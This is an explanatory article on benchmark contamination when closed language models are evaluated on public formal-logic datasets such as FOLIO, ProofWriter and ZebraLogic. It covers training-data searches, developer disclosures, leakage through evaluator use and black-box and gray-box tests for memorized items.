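# Benchmark contamination when closed language models are tested on public formal-logic datasets

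## Contamination, closed models and the public logic datasets

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains the problems it is later tested on, their answers, or close equivalents. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and researchers compare models by the share each one gets right. In formal-logic benchmarks, the model is given a few premises and must work out what follows from them. Most of these benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the problems, usually with the answers, and the files can end up in the web text that companies use to train their next models.

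Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning people can use them only through a company's service and the company discloses neither the training data nor the weights (the numbers set in training). Someone who tests a closed model on a public logic dataset therefore has to infer from indirect evidence whether the model was trained on the problems.

### What a score is supposed to predict

A model's score on the 204 problems in the validation set of FOLIO, a well-known logic dataset, matters mainly because those problems represent all the problems of the same kind that the model has never seen. As in an opinion poll, accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the rest if the sample resembles the population and the model handles the sampled problems as it would any others.

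Prior exposure breaks the second condition. Suppose that a model solves a share p of unseen problems and a share m of the problems it saw in training, and that it saw a fraction α of the benchmark, the exposed fraction. If the exposed problems are no easier than the others, its expected score is

(1 − α)p + αm,

which exceeds p by α(m − p). A model that solves 60% of new problems, saw 30% of the benchmark and remembers every answer will score 72%. Adding more problems doesn't help if the model has seen the same share of those too. The formula also has a less obvious consequence: where m equals p, exposure leaves the score alone. Evidence that a problem was in the training data is therefore not yet evidence that the score is too high.

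In the position paper *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguish two harms of contamination. The first is that contaminated models rank too high relative to clean ones. The second, which they consider worse, is that researchers who test a scientific hypothesis on a contaminated model may publish a wrong conclusion and discard a right one. In logic, the hypothesis is usually that a model can carry out deductions, and researchers can't tell from a label alone whether the model deduced it or remembered it.

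### A small problem in first-order logic

First-order logic is a formal language with predicates, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), in which a writer can state premises and conclusions exactly. The arrow → means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not". An invented example:

- Every violinist reads music: ∀x(Violinist(x) → ReadsMusic(x))
- Nobody who reads music is bored: ∀x(ReadsMusic(x) → ¬Bored(x))
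- Mia is a violinist: Violinist(Mia)
- Conclusion to judge, "Mia is bored": Bored(Mia)

The derivation takes four lines.

1. Violinist(Mia) → ReadsMusic(Mia). The first premise holds for everyone, so it holds for Mia. Logicians call this step universal instantiation.
2. ReadsMusic(Mia). This follows from line 1 and the third premise by modus ponens, the rule that "if A then B" and A together give B.
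3. ReadsMusic(Mia) → ¬Bored(Mia), which is the second premise applied to Mia.
4. ¬Bored(Mia), from lines 2 and 3, again by modus ponens.

The premises prove the negation of the conclusion, so the problem's entailment label is *false*. The label would be *true* if the premises proved the conclusion, and *uncertain* if they proved neither the conclusion nor its negation. Without the third premise, nothing follows about Mia's mood, so the label would be *uncertain*. Some datasets instead use a closed-world assumption, which treats anything unprovable as false. These datasets have two labels, and the shortened problem's label would still be *false*.

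Software can settle such questions without a language model. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) compares three such programs, including the theorem prover Prover9 and Microsoft's solver Z3, which checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The three premises here cannot all be true together with the conclusion, Bored(Mia), so the label is false. If they contradicted the conclusion's negation instead, the label would be true.

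### Kinds of exposure

If the Mia problem belonged to a public benchmark, an **exact duplicate** would be a training text that matched it word for word or nearly so, such as a copy of the dataset file on a code-sharing site. A **semantic duplicate** would have the same content in different words: "All violin players can read a score, people who can read a score never get bored, and Mia plays the violin. Is she bored?" A search for matching strings would miss it, as it would miss a German translation. If the violinists became welders and the scores became blueprints, the content would be new but the proof would be the same. Whether that version still counts as a close equivalent is a judgment call, one that comes up constantly with problems made from templates.

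Answers can leak with the problem or separately from it. A results file that pairs a problem's number with the word "false" leaks the label, and a worked solution ("Mia reads music, so she isn't bored") leaks the reasoning too. *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides such solutions for FOLIO: step-by-step proofs of its 1,430 conclusions, written by trained annotators, with some up to 20 steps long. The proofs are useful for research, but they would also help a model that was trained on them before being tested on FOLIO.

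Sainz and colleagues consider exposure to the labels of the test problems the most harmful case and say it completely invalidates the experiment. They treat exposure to a benchmark's training problems as less harmful. Models developed on those same problems can still be compared with each other, but researchers can't claim that a model solved the task without training on it. They also list exposure to the raw text without labels and to the instructions annotators followed.

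**Task familiarity** is practice on many problems of the benchmark's type without exposure to the benchmark's own problems. A model that trained on ten thousand generated chains of "every A is a B" would solve the Mia problem without having seen it. This is not contamination by the definition above, and the score still predicts accuracy on further problems of the same type, but it no longer supports a conclusion about deduction in general. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare this to a student who drills for an exam. The drill usually helps with new problems of the same type, but a student who never grasped the principle may fail when a practiced problem changes slightly.

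### The datasets

Most of the evidence in this area comes from seven public datasets. They differ a good deal in what counts as an answer, and so in how well a model can score by guessing.

| Dataset | What the model must return | Size | Origin | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | True, false or uncertain | 487 stories, about 1,430 conclusions | Human writers, partly from templates | 33% |
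| ProofWriter | True or false, in some versions also unknown | Five sets of 100,000 questions | Program | 50% or 33% |
| PrOntoQA | True or false | Open-ended; tests often use 200 | Program | 50% |
| AR-LSAT | One of five options | 2,046 questions | Law school admission tests, 1991–2016 | 20% |
| ZebraLogic | A completely filled grid | 1,000 puzzles | Program | About 2% overall |
| Knights and Knaves | The role of every person | 100 test puzzles for each group size | Program | 25% with two people, 0.4% with eight |
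| miniF2F | A proof that software accepts | 488 statements | Mathematics contests and courses | Practically 0% |

**FOLIO** is the closest to ordinary prose. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes 980 hours of work by students and researchers. The annotators wrote 304 of the stories from scratch, taking topics from random Wikipedia pages, and built the other 183 on templates that chain syllogisms. Each story has several premises and about three conclusions, each paired with a first-order formula. The paper reports 203 validation problems, but the file in common use has 204. People who knew first-order logic got 96% of the test set right, compared with 62% for people who didn't. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 64% after seeing eight solved examples.

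GPT-4 scored 75% on the stories written from scratch and 53% on the template-based ones. Schoelkopf and colleagues offer two explanations: the template-based stories need longer chains of reasoning, and GPT-4 may have seen texts in training with logical patterns similar to those in the stories written from scratch. An older, smaller model that they trained on FOLIO did slightly better on the template-based stories, 63% against 61%. Both explanations fit GPT-4's scores, so the scores alone can't show whether contamination contributed to the gap.

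In the more recent *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five current models, most of them their makers' lighter versions. They removed 22 validation problems with known errors and kept 182. Asked for the label alone, the models scored between 67.0% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and 85.2% (Qwen 3.5 Flash). When a theorem prover checked the models' steps and retried the problems they had marked uncertain, all five scored between 87.4% and 89.0%.

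Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) generated the questions in **ProofWriter** automatically. They took small random logic programs, computed what follows from each, and used templates to turn the facts and rules into English sentences such as "If someone is young and not kind then they are big." The five sets differ in the longest chain of reasoning they require, from none to five steps. Evaluators usually use a subset. For example, Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna (2024), in *Logic-LM++*, used 600 five-step questions, on which GPT-4 scored 53% when it answered directly. On Canoğlu and Qara's sample of 225 questions, with one to five steps, GPT-5 Nano scored 96.4% answering directly, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 53.3%.

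The Mia problem closely resembles a question from **PrOntoQA**. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) describes the dataset's generator, a program that arranges three to ten concepts in a chain, follows the chain to make a proof, and writes the result in simple sentences. Solving the questions requires only one rule, modus ponens. In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and the question is whether it's true that Fae is not herbivorous. Since a model might already know this about cats, the generator can also use made-up concepts. That keeps general knowledge out of the test, but it doesn't prevent a model from remembering a particular question once somebody has published it. PrOntoQA also no longer separates strong models. In Canoğlu and Qara's test, four of the five models got all 200 questions right with a bare label.

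The questions in **AR-LSAT** are the "logic games" of the American law school admission test, the LSAT. In one, seven directors each serve on committee X or committee Y under five rules, and the test-taker has to pick the arrangement that could be true. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, collected 2,046 such questions from nearly 90 exams; *From LSAT* (2021) gives a total of 2,091. The questions existed as exam papers for years before they became a benchmark, so a model's training data could include them even if it doesn't include the dataset. Early models did little better than chance, and GPT-4 scored 33% in Kirtania and colleagues' test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a perfect score on an exam from April 2025, which is newer than the training data of every model in the study. That exam has 50 logical reasoning questions and 27 reading questions but no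 logic games, so the result doesn't transfer directly to AR-LSAT.

A **ZebraLogic** puzzle describes a row of houses and asks who lives in each, what they drink, what their hobby is and so on. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generates each puzzle by filling a grid at random, listing the clues that are true of it, and then deleting clues for as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible grids, from 4 for the smallest puzzles (two houses and two attributes) to about 1.4 × 10^17 for the largest (six of each). The dataset has 40 puzzles in each of 25 sizes, and filling every grid at random would solve about 2% of them, nearly all with two houses. The paper's early 2025 results are for models that are now several generations old. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81.0% overall and 42.5% of the largest group,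 while Claude Sonnet 3.5, which doesn't work through a long chain of reasoning first, solved 36.2% and 1.0%.

In a **Knights and Knaves** puzzle, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ava says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." If Ben were telling the truth, Ava would be a knight who had lied about him, so Ben is the knave and Ava is the knight. Xie and colleagues built a program that generates and solves such puzzles for two to eight people, and they count an answer as correct only when every role is right. In 2024, o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles, while the best of the other models they tried solved 11%.

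**miniF2F** tests whether a model can write a formal proof, so it has no labels to guess or remember. A model may still have seen a proof in training, or an informal solution that it then translates. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) translated problems from the AMC, the AIME, the International Mathematical Olympiad and ordinary coursework into the languages of proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check a proof line by line. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the English and formal versions disagreed in more than half of the problems. After they corrected both, the best result for a system that goes from the English problem to a checked proof rose from 40% to 70%. Faulty statements alone accounted for that 30-point gap, so a change in score between two versions of a benchmark is not necessarily a sign of memorization.

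### What sets logic data apart

A three-way label carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, so the entire answer key of FOLIO's validation set would fit into roughly 40 bytes. A model could easily memorize it, as long as it can match each label to its problem. A correct label is also weak evidence of either memorization or reasoning, because a model that does neither would still get a third of the labels right by guessing. The large ZebraLogic grids are almost impossible to fill in correctly by guessing, so a correct grid means that the model either solved the puzzle or had memorized the answer.

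Generated problems resemble each other closely. Schoelkopf and colleagues counted 101 different words and 48 sentence structures in ProofWriter, against 4,351 words and 76 structures in FOLIO. Unrelated ProofWriter questions will therefore share whole phrases, so a string search over training data can raise false alarms. Public generators also let a developer produce a million practice puzzles without using the benchmark, so a model can become familiar with the task without seeing the test questions. With very small puzzles, this distinction disappears because so few combinations exist. Xie and colleagues could make only 200 training puzzles for two people. For eight people, they estimated around 10^24 distinct puzzles, which makes an accidental repeat effectively impossible.

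Several of the datasets are also small. For a score of 80% on 204 FOLIO problems, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 5.5 points either way. FOLIO has about three conclusions per story, so the 204 problems use only about seventy sets of premises, which makes the effective sample smaller than 204. Exposure is also likely to be clustered, because a web page that reproduces one story exposes the premises of several problems.

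Rewritten logic problems are easier to check than rewritten history questions, which need a historian to confirm that the answer still holds. After renaming a character, reordering the premises or swapping in new predicates, an evaluator can run the formulas through a solver and confirm the label in moments. However, this checks only the formulas, which may leave out something the English implies. Lam and colleagues give the example of a premise that people like Mark love barbecue, followed by the question of whether Mark is human. Any reader can answer, but a solver can't, because no premise states that Mark is human. Bad translations can cause worse errors. The prover in Canoğlu and Qara's system replaced a model's "uncertain" with a wrong label in 52 cases. In 41 of them, the premises contradicted each other after translation into logic, which allows a prover to derive any conclusion.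 A person therefore needs to check the English of a rewritten problem, even when a solver has checked the logic.

### What a closed model hides

A researcher can search an open training set for Mia by name, but someone evaluating a closed model knows neither what text went in nor what the company filtered out. Sainz and colleagues identify three stages at which benchmark problems can enter: the first large-scale training on web text, later fine-tuning on selected examples, and retraining after release on what users have typed. Because of the third stage, evaluation can itself cause contamination. An evaluator who sends FOLIO to a company's service gives the company the problems, and some of the answers too if the prompt includes solved examples. Sainz and colleagues argue that companies have a strong commercial reason to study such inputs and retrain their models where performance is poor.

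The model behind a given name can also change. When Lam and colleagues reran an earlier experiment that used GPT-3.5 to translate ProofWriter problems into code for a solver, the share of translations that ran had dropped from 99% to 20%, because the model now kept leaving out a closing bracket. A contamination test result likewise applies to a version of the model that may no longer exist a few months later.

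The working of reasoning models is also often hidden. Lin and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, produced about 5,300 hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) per ZebraLogic puzzle, roughly ten times the number of visible tokens produced by GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. An evaluator who could read the hidden tokens might see whether the model had worked through the clues or written down the completed grid immediately.

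Testers can use a closed model only through the company's service, and companies differ in how much access they give. Under **black-box access**, the tester sees only the text that the model returns. Under **gray-box access**, the tester also sees the probabilities that the model gives to words, which can reveal fainter traces of memory. For example, a black-box tester can supply the first two premises of the Mia problem and check whether the model continues with "Mia is a violinist". If it writes "Tom is a violinist", the tester has learned little. A gray-box tester might also see that "Mia" came a close second with a probability of 30%, although hundreds of other names would have fit equally well. A high probability is not proof of memory, however, because some words are easy to predict. After "every violinist reads", the word "music" is likely in any model, whether or not the problem was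 in its training data.

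## Searching open training data and reading developers' disclosures

A few developers publish the text their models learned from, so outsiders can search it for benchmark problems. One such search found about half of ZebraLogic in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Companies with closed models can run the same searches on their own data, but outsiders learn only what the companies choose to report.

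### Matching words and matching meaning

The standard method is to search for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a benchmark problem shares with a training text. The Olmo team's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a filter that splits each test problem into 8-grams and removes any training example that contains at least half of them. The team used this filter on all the data for the training stages after pretraining, the first large-scale training on web text.

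The Mia problem has 17 words: "Every violinist reads music. Nobody who reads music is bored. Mia is a violinist. Mia is bored." A word-for-word copy shares all ten of its overlapping 8-grams. If someone changes "Mia" to "Tom", only three still match, because the other seven include the name. That is less than half, so the filter misses the copy. A rule that looks for any 50 shared characters would still catch it, since the first two premises haven't changed. But no such rule would catch the reworded version that begins "All violin players can read a score", because it shares no two consecutive words with the original.

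Looser matching rules catch more copies but also flag more text that isn't copied from the benchmark. The Olmo team had to write exceptions for stock phrases and for strings of mathematical symbols.

To find semantic duplicates, researchers compare embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity,

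cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The reworded Mia problem would probably score high. Unfortunately, so would a version in which Mia is *not* a violinist, although the correct label changes from false to uncertain. The version about welders and blueprints, which has the same proof, would probably score lower. Embeddings follow the topic of a text more closely than its logic, so a high similarity only produces a candidate, and a person or another model still has to compare the two texts.

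Some developers use both methods. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which covers a cybersecurity model, describes 8-gram matching followed by an embedding search for paraphrases.

### The search of Olmo 3's data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded all the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They then searched this text for the nearest matches to the problems in four benchmarks: ZebraLogic, the programming sets MBPP and CodeForces, and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a program builds around a tree of facts and inferences.

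For the programming problems, a language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the positives. Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Those figures depend on a broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, so a more general problem with the same solution would count. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which thousands of programmers have written without knowing about MBPP. However, the judge was stricter than human labelers. On 190 hand-labeled pairs, it accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of some kinds of real duplicates.

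*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026) reports that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles appeared as exact copies, with their solutions, in the dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning, the last training stage. The true share could be higher, since the count considers only the ten nearest matches for each puzzle. Among puzzles with at least four houses and four attributes, the share was 70% or more. An earlier version of the paper gave 70% for the whole benchmark. The latest version corrects this in the main text, though an appendix still opens with the old figure. It also reports that the Olmo team has since fixed the contamination.

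For MuSR, the search found no semantic duplicates, and the closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.4. The paper's earlier version concluded that Olmo 3's datasets contain none, but the latest version correctly limits the claim to the text searched. If the pretraining data contained k copies of a problem, a 1% sample would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10% for ten copies and reaches 50% only at 69. The result is therefore strong evidence that the fine-tuning data contains no duplicates, but only weak evidence for the pretraining data.

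The filter described in *Olmo 3* should have removed the ZebraLogic problems that got through, since a verbatim copy contains 100% of a problem's 8-grams. Most likely, something went wrong when the team applied the filter. *Olmo 3* reports a similar mistake in another of the team's filters, whose first version missed SQuAD, a reading benchmark, because of a preprocessing error. So a developer can describe an adequate method in good faith and still train on the test set. Outsiders caught the ZebraLogic mistake only because they had the data.

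### Did the copies raise Olmo's score?

Olmo 3 Instruct went through three training stages after pretraining. It first imitated worked answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally attempted problems itself, with training making the better-scoring attempts more likely (reinforcement learning). The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.0%, 28.4% and 32.9% on ZebraLogic after the three stages. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data, so they attribute the rise after preference training to better general reasoning. They think the rise after reinforcement learning is likely due to training directly on the puzzles.

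The rise of 4.5 points is not noise. The scores are averages of three runs, and the Olmo team puts the typical standard deviation between runs on ZebraLogic at about 0.6 points. But the same stage also raised scores on other benchmarks, as *Olmo 3* reports:

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
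| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions, in English) | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 |

A model that gains 20.8 points on AIME could easily gain 4.5 points on logic puzzles without having seen them. The last two rows are evidence against this explanation, because the Olmo team groups those benchmarks with ZebraLogic under "reasoning" and their scores barely changed. The reinforcement data consisted largely of mathematics, programming and instruction-following, so one would expect the biggest gains in mathematics, and it's hard to say how much should carry over to grid puzzles.

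Although half the benchmark was exposed, solutions included, the model did not come close to memorizing all of those answers. If it had, it would have scored at least 49.5%, even if it had failed all the other puzzles. If the copies account for the entire rise and accuracy on the other puzzles stayed the same, accuracy on the exposed puzzles rose by 4.5/0.495, or about nine points.

The way reinforcement learning works may explain this. The model makes several attempts at a puzzle and receives a score for each, without reading the solution. The Olmo procedure throws out a puzzle's attempts if they all earn the same score, so the model learns nothing from a puzzle it gets completely wrong every time. This is most likely to happen with the larger grids, where the copies were most common.

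Overall, the attribution is plausible but unproven. A better test would compare exposed and unexposed puzzles of the same grid size before and after the reinforcement stage. If only the exposed ones improved, memorization or practice on those particular puzzles would be the natural explanation. If both groups improved equally, there would be no sign that the model had memorized particular puzzles, although practice on the copies might have helped with the rest as well. (In their own fine-tuning experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some problems of a benchmark can raise scores on the others.)

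The Olmo team's work shows that exposure to benchmark data does not reliably inflate scores. The team compared two training runs that differed only in whether benchmark matches had been removed from the data. Removing them lowered the scores on some benchmarks, including SQuAD. But the model trained on the cleaned data did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely. The team repeats an explanation from the developers of another open model, that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

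### What developers report

The companies behind closed models usually describe a filter but don't release the data. OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3 describes a search for shared 13-grams, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a search for shared 50-character strings. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety and testing report that accompanies the model, also describes a filtering pipeline.

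Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced these filters and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had found for the two programming benchmarks. The GPT-4 method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, while the Opus 4.5 pipeline removed 0.8% and 0.04%. Combined, all the methods they tried removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to string matching because some of the duplicates came from data that the Olmo team had already filtered that way, which removed many of the easy cases. Companies may also do more than they publish. Still, the filters are built to find shared text, which most of these pairs lack.

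Developers can make a report more informative without releasing any data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, lists how many fine-tuning examples the developers removed from each source because they matched evaluation benchmarks. They removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.4%) from one multilingual collection and none from many of the others. Any company could publish such a table for a closed model, broken down by benchmark. Readers would learn much more from an entry such as "FOLIO: 0 matches" or "FOLIO: 140 matches, removed" than from a description of the filter alone. As with Olmo, they would still have to trust that the filter had run properly.

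Developers sometimes disclose that a benchmark has leaked. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The benchmark had been a standard measure in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

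The first concerns flawed tasks rather than contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name missing from the task description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of the tests or solutions would be unlikely to score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

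The second reason is that models already knew some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

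This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall or how much the recall raised its score. The published evidence comes from what the models wrote, even for GPT-5.2, whose training data OpenAI could have searched. Among logic datasets, AR-LSAT is the closest parallel because, like SWE-bench, it was made from material that had been public for a long time (code and release notes in SWE-bench's case).

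### Leakage through use

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, tried to measure how often evaluators had given ChatGPT benchmark problems in its first year. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website unless the user opted out. The company did not train on data sent through its API, the interface for software, or its business products.

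Of 212 relevant papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 90 reported work in which researchers had used the website. Together, these researchers had sent about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. OpenAI could have used these examples, but nobody outside the company knows which ones it did use. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had sent the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample, and found no sign that any of them had opted out. They counted only the largest amount when several papers had used different amounts of the same dataset, which lowers the estimate.

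A company would have trouble filtering out this material even if it tried. Evaluators add instructions to each problem, shorten it or deliberately reword it, so string matching fails for the same reasons as with the Mia problem. The instructions may make the text more useful for training than a bare copy of the dataset, because they describe the task. Some evaluators also included solved examples with their labels, which Balloccu and colleagues consider the worst case.

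A fairly simple remedy is to use the API or a business account, or to opt out, and to check the provider's current terms before sending any data. Researchers seem to have adopted this practice quickly. Use of the website in published evaluations fell sharply after OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API in March 2023, although some researchers kept using the website until that September, often because it was free. These precautions protect a dataset only from leaks through the evaluator's own use. They don't affect copies already on the web, and evaluators cannot verify that a company follows its policy.

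### Marker strings

Dataset authors can make filtering easier by putting a marker in their files, usually called a canary string. This is a long random sequence of characters that occurs nowhere else. A developer who finds it in a document can discard the document without comparing it with any benchmark. In its post on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that authors password-protect their datasets.

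The marker works only while it stays with the problems. If the Mia problem were in a marked file and someone pasted it into a forum post or a solved exercise sheet, the string would not be copied with it. The string is also lost when a program extracts the problems and converts them to another format, which is the normal first step in building a fine-tuning dataset. Markers don't help with text older than the benchmark, such as the LSAT papers. They also depend on companies' cooperation, and a company that ignores them faces no consequences unless somebody notices.

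### From an open corpus to a closed one

Olmo 3 is a small model from a research institute, so its contamination rate can't be used to estimate the rates of other developers' models. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models to be more contaminated, because their training data is probably much larger and because companies now often have models rephrase existing text to produce more of it, which creates many semantic duplicates. These are reasonable arguments rather than measurements. Larger companies also have the resources to filter more thoroughly than a 1% sample allows, and some may do so. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating Olmo as unusually contaminated just because they could inspect its data.

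Benchmark problems can get into a closed model's training data the same way they got into Olmo's. The Olmo team built its training data partly from collections that other groups had published, and it traced much of the contamination it found to two of these, Flan and Nemotron. Some collections contained a benchmark's complete validation or test set, reformatted with a template. A company that uses the same collections will train on the same benchmark problems unless its own filter catches them. Olmo's fine-tuning data is also public, so the ZebraLogic copies may have reached other models before the team fixed the error.

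The search covered only one of the seven logic datasets, ZebraLogic, so it gives no direct evidence about the other six. FOLIO, with its few hundred stories and public labels, could be in every large training set or in almost none. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for two reasoning benchmarks, both public, and found about half of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but none of MuSR. For a closed model, the exposed fraction α could be anywhere in that range or above it, and a description of the company's filter does little to narrow the range.

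## Testing a closed model for memorized items

An evaluator who can't search a company's training data can still test the model directly. If a model recites a whole FOLIO story after reading its first sentence, it has almost certainly seen that story. But a model may also have learned from a problem without being able to recite it, so researchers have developed tests for subtler signs of training. These tests all compare the model's behavior with how it would be expected to behave if it had never seen the problems, and establishing that baseline is much of the difficulty.

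| Test | Sign of exposure | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The model finishes a problem in its original words | Black-box |
| Quiz | The model picks the original from among close paraphrases | Black-box |
| Hidden option | The model fills in an answer option that the tester removed | Black-box |
| Order | The published order of the problems is more probable than shuffled orders | Gray-box |
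| Context (CoDeC) | Other problems from the dataset don't help the model predict this one | Gray-box |
| Context, selected words | The same, judged from the returned text | Black-box, if the tester can write the start of the model's reply |

### Finishing a problem or recognizing it

Golchin and Surdeanu's *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) describes an early version of the completion test. The tester gives the model the first part of a problem and asks for the rest, once with the name of the dataset and split (training, validation or test) and once without. If the reply matches the true ending much better when the prompt names the dataset, the model was probably trained on the problem as part of that dataset. In a second version, the tester uses GPT-4 to classify whether the reply copies the original.

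The test depends on exact wording. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each problem and sampled 16 endings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best overlap with the true ending averaged 0.55 for the school mathematics set GSM8K and 0.21 for a paraphrased version. The test is therefore a poor way to look for semantic duplicates, which made up most of the exposure that Spiesberger and colleagues found for programming problems in Olmo 3's data. Naming the dataset may not help either, because a developer can easily leave the name out when adding benchmark problems to a fine-tuning file.

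Golchin and Surdeanu's later test, *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025), checks whether a model can recognize a text, which is easier than reciting it. The test gives the model five options: the original problem, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". The model replies with a single letter, which also gets around filters that stop some models from reproducing copyrighted text.

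Models tend to favor certain letters, so the tester first runs a quiz without any originals, using four paraphrases of each problem. Suppose that in 100 questions the model picks B only 12 times, fewer than the 20 one would expect by chance. B is then a safe place for the originals, since the model has no habit of choosing it. If it now picks B 45 times, the upper estimate of contamination is 45%. The lower estimate corrects for the 12% that the model picked anyway:

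(0.45 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.375, or 37.5%.

If several letters are unpopular, the tester tries each one and keeps the best result. In experiments on models from 2023, Golchin and Surdeanu found much more contamination with the quiz than with the completion test.

The correction removes a preference for a letter, but not for the original's style. Swapping synonyms into a logic problem can easily spoil it. If "reads music" becomes "reads scores" in one premise of the Mia problem but not in the next, the chain of inference breaks, and a careful reader could spot the intact version without having seen it before. A ProofWriter original follows the template ("If someone is young and not kind then they are big"), while a paraphrase might use "youthful" and "large", so any model that knows the template could pick the original. An evaluator could check for this by running the same quiz on newly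 generated, unpublished questions.

Hiding an answer option works only for multiple-choice questions, so among the seven logic datasets it can be used only on AR-LSAT. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* that such tests often miss contamination.

Lan and colleagues propose a text-only test that doesn't rely on wording. They tell the model to answer immediately, without reasoning, and compare its accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on versions with different numbers. A model that has learned the answers should do better on the originals. Their method for rewriting problems works for numerical questions, so logic problems would need another one. A closed reasoning model may also reason in hidden tokens before it answers, without the tester being able to tell.

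### The published order

The order of problems in a dataset file is usually arbitrary, so a model that assigns the published order a higher probability than a random one was probably trained on the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a statistical test. The tester joins the problems into one long text, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its words, and repeats this for many shuffled copies. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order would score higher than all of 99 shuffles only one time in 100. The tester can therefore set the rate of false alarms in advance, which the completion test and the quiz don't allow. The test uses log-probabilities, so it requires gray-box access despite the paper's title.

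Oren and colleagues tried the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of several test sets. It detected every test set that appeared ten or more times, but only about half of those that appeared two to four times. In real models, they found evidence of contamination only in Mistral, an open model, on a set of easy science questions. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), by contrast, reports that on multilingual datasets the same test flagged all but one of the open 7-billion-parameter models it covered.

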